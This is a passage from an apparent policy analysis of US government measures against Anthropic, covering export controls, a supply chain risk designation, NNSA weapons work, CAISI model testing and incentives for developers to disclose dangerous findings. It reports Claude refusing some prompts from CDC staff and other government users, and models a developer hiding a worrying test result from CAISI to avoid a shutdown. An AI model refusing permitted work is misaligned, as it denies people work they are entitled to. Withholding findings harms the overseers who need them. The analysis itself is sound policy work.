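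EFF does not claim to know whether the controls were another punishment for Anthropic or a misguided security measure. OpenAI also faced restrictions, on the rollout of GPT-5.6 and on sharing new models with the British institute, so security was probably at least part of the reason. But OpenAI did not have to shut down a model it had already released.

EFF's constitutional argument draws on the 1990s, when it fought export controls on encryption software and helped to establish that computer code can be speech. The comparison is imperfect because programmers publish source code partly so that others can learn from reading it, while people learn little from reading a model's weights. Anthropic was also selling access to a service without publishing any weights. Users' right to receive information may be a better basis for a challenge. No court appears to have ruled on the controls on Anthropic,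 so the government can still cite them as a precedent.

### What happened to weapons work and testing

The February ban affected the NNSA's work within days. According to the California judgment, the agency told its teams to "pause work" that used both its funding and Anthropic's AI, and it sent the company stop-work orders. These steps went further than the contract review that the NNSA announced at the time. It is unclear whether the orders covered the nuclear classifier, but the agency is unlikely to have kept checking the classifier's labels while telling Anthropic to stop work.

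Lin's March injunction barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order, and in August she ruled that the Energy Department's steps to end its use of Claude had been unlawful. The surviving designation applies to the Defense Department, while the NNSA is part of the Energy Department. The NNSA could therefore resume the work, but there is no public evidence that it has. The rulings restored Anthropic's right to be considered for federal work, but they did not require officials to answer its questions about nuclear weapons.

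CAISI's testing seems to have been less affected. Offices in the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, removed Anthropic's products from their systems in early March, but a spokesperson confirmed in May that CAISI's partnership with Anthropic was continuing. Testing a company's model is different from buying it, and an agency that considers a supplier dangerous has more reason to examine its products. It is not known whether CAISI paused any tests in March, before the injunction.

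Anthropic and the government also continued to cooperate on hacking. Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies on Mythos before giving anyone outside the company access, and later gave access to government partners. On 17 April, Amodei and White House officials discussed ways to work together on it. According to news reports cited in the judgment, the NSA and NASA began using Mythos around that time. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had called Anthropic a "hostile party" six weeks earlier.

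Lin took this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. The inference is persuasive for the government-wide ban but less so for military systems, because an agency can sensibly use a model to look for software bugs, where people can check the results, and still not want it in a weapon.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates a different problem for work on misuse. If training a model not to do certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, then a safeguard against weapons questions could also support a supply chain risk designation whenever it interferes with government work. The majority relied partly on Claude's past refusals of tasks for government users, even though Anthropic had since resolved the problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

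An incident the government cited in the California case shows how this could happen. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts from CDC staff. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. The judgment does not describe the prompts, but if they concerned dangerous pathogens, the remedy would be trusted access, as it is for vaccine researchers. A developer that feared a designation might instead weaken the filter for everyone, which would make misuse easier.

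A designation on these grounds is still unlikely, because officials would have to find a national security risk and they have encouraged developers to build safeguards against weapons questions. But developers can't be sure from the ruling where the limit is.

### Sharing findings with a government that can punish

There is no evidence that officials used a confidential test result against Anthropic in either dispute. The ban followed a public argument about a contract, and the stated reason for the export controls was an ability the company had already advertised. But a developer that gives the government a worrying finding now has to consider how else officials might use it.

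Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model earns $50 million a day and its developer discovers that it helps novices grow a dangerous virus. If the developer tells CAISI, there is a 5% chance that officials will order a nineteen-day shutdown, which would cost $950 million in revenue. The expected cost of telling CAISI is about $48 million. The developer could avoid that cost by adding a filter and saying nothing, since the testing agreements do not require it to report anything. CAISI would then lose the chance to check the filter or to look for the same problem in other companies' models.

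This assumes that the finding would stay secret, but it might not. A developer that concealed such a result would face lawsuits and perhaps much harsher treatment if an attack followed. It may also expect officials to find the problem themselves. For the most serious findings, these risks could easily outweigh the expected losses from a shutdown. Fear of punishment is more likely to make developers withhold ambiguous results, such as those from a small trial that suggests some uplift but doesn't prove it. A second opinion from government scientists would be most useful for those results.

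The government's power to coerce developers can also encourage them to cooperate. Anthropic kept briefing officials after the ban, and both it and OpenAI signed the White House Accord in September. But a developer can sign every agreement and deliver every model on time while volunteering less about what it has found, and counting agreements or completed tests would not reveal this.

People in the industry have said they expect such an effect. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the measures against Anthropic threatened "professional debate" among those who best understand the technology's potential for catastrophic misuse. They were supporting Anthropic in the lawsuit and making a prediction, so their statement is weak evidence that anyone has already withheld findings. Better evidence would be hard to get, because a developer that withholds a finding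 is unlikely to announce it.

American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not use a report to punish the pilot unless it involves an accident or a crime. AI testing could not copy this exactly. CAISI has agreements with only five developers, so removing a developer's name would do little to hide its identity. Officials may also need to act on a report because the model it describes may still be dangerous.

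The government could make a narrower promise that officials may use a shared finding to seek safeguards on the model concerned, or to delay it where the law permits, but not to cancel unrelated contracts or restrict the developer's other products. Developers could not rely on this much unless Congress wrote it into law, because an administration can withdraw its own promise. A statute would also let a developer enforce the limits in court without having to prove, as Anthropic did, that officials had acted out of resentment.
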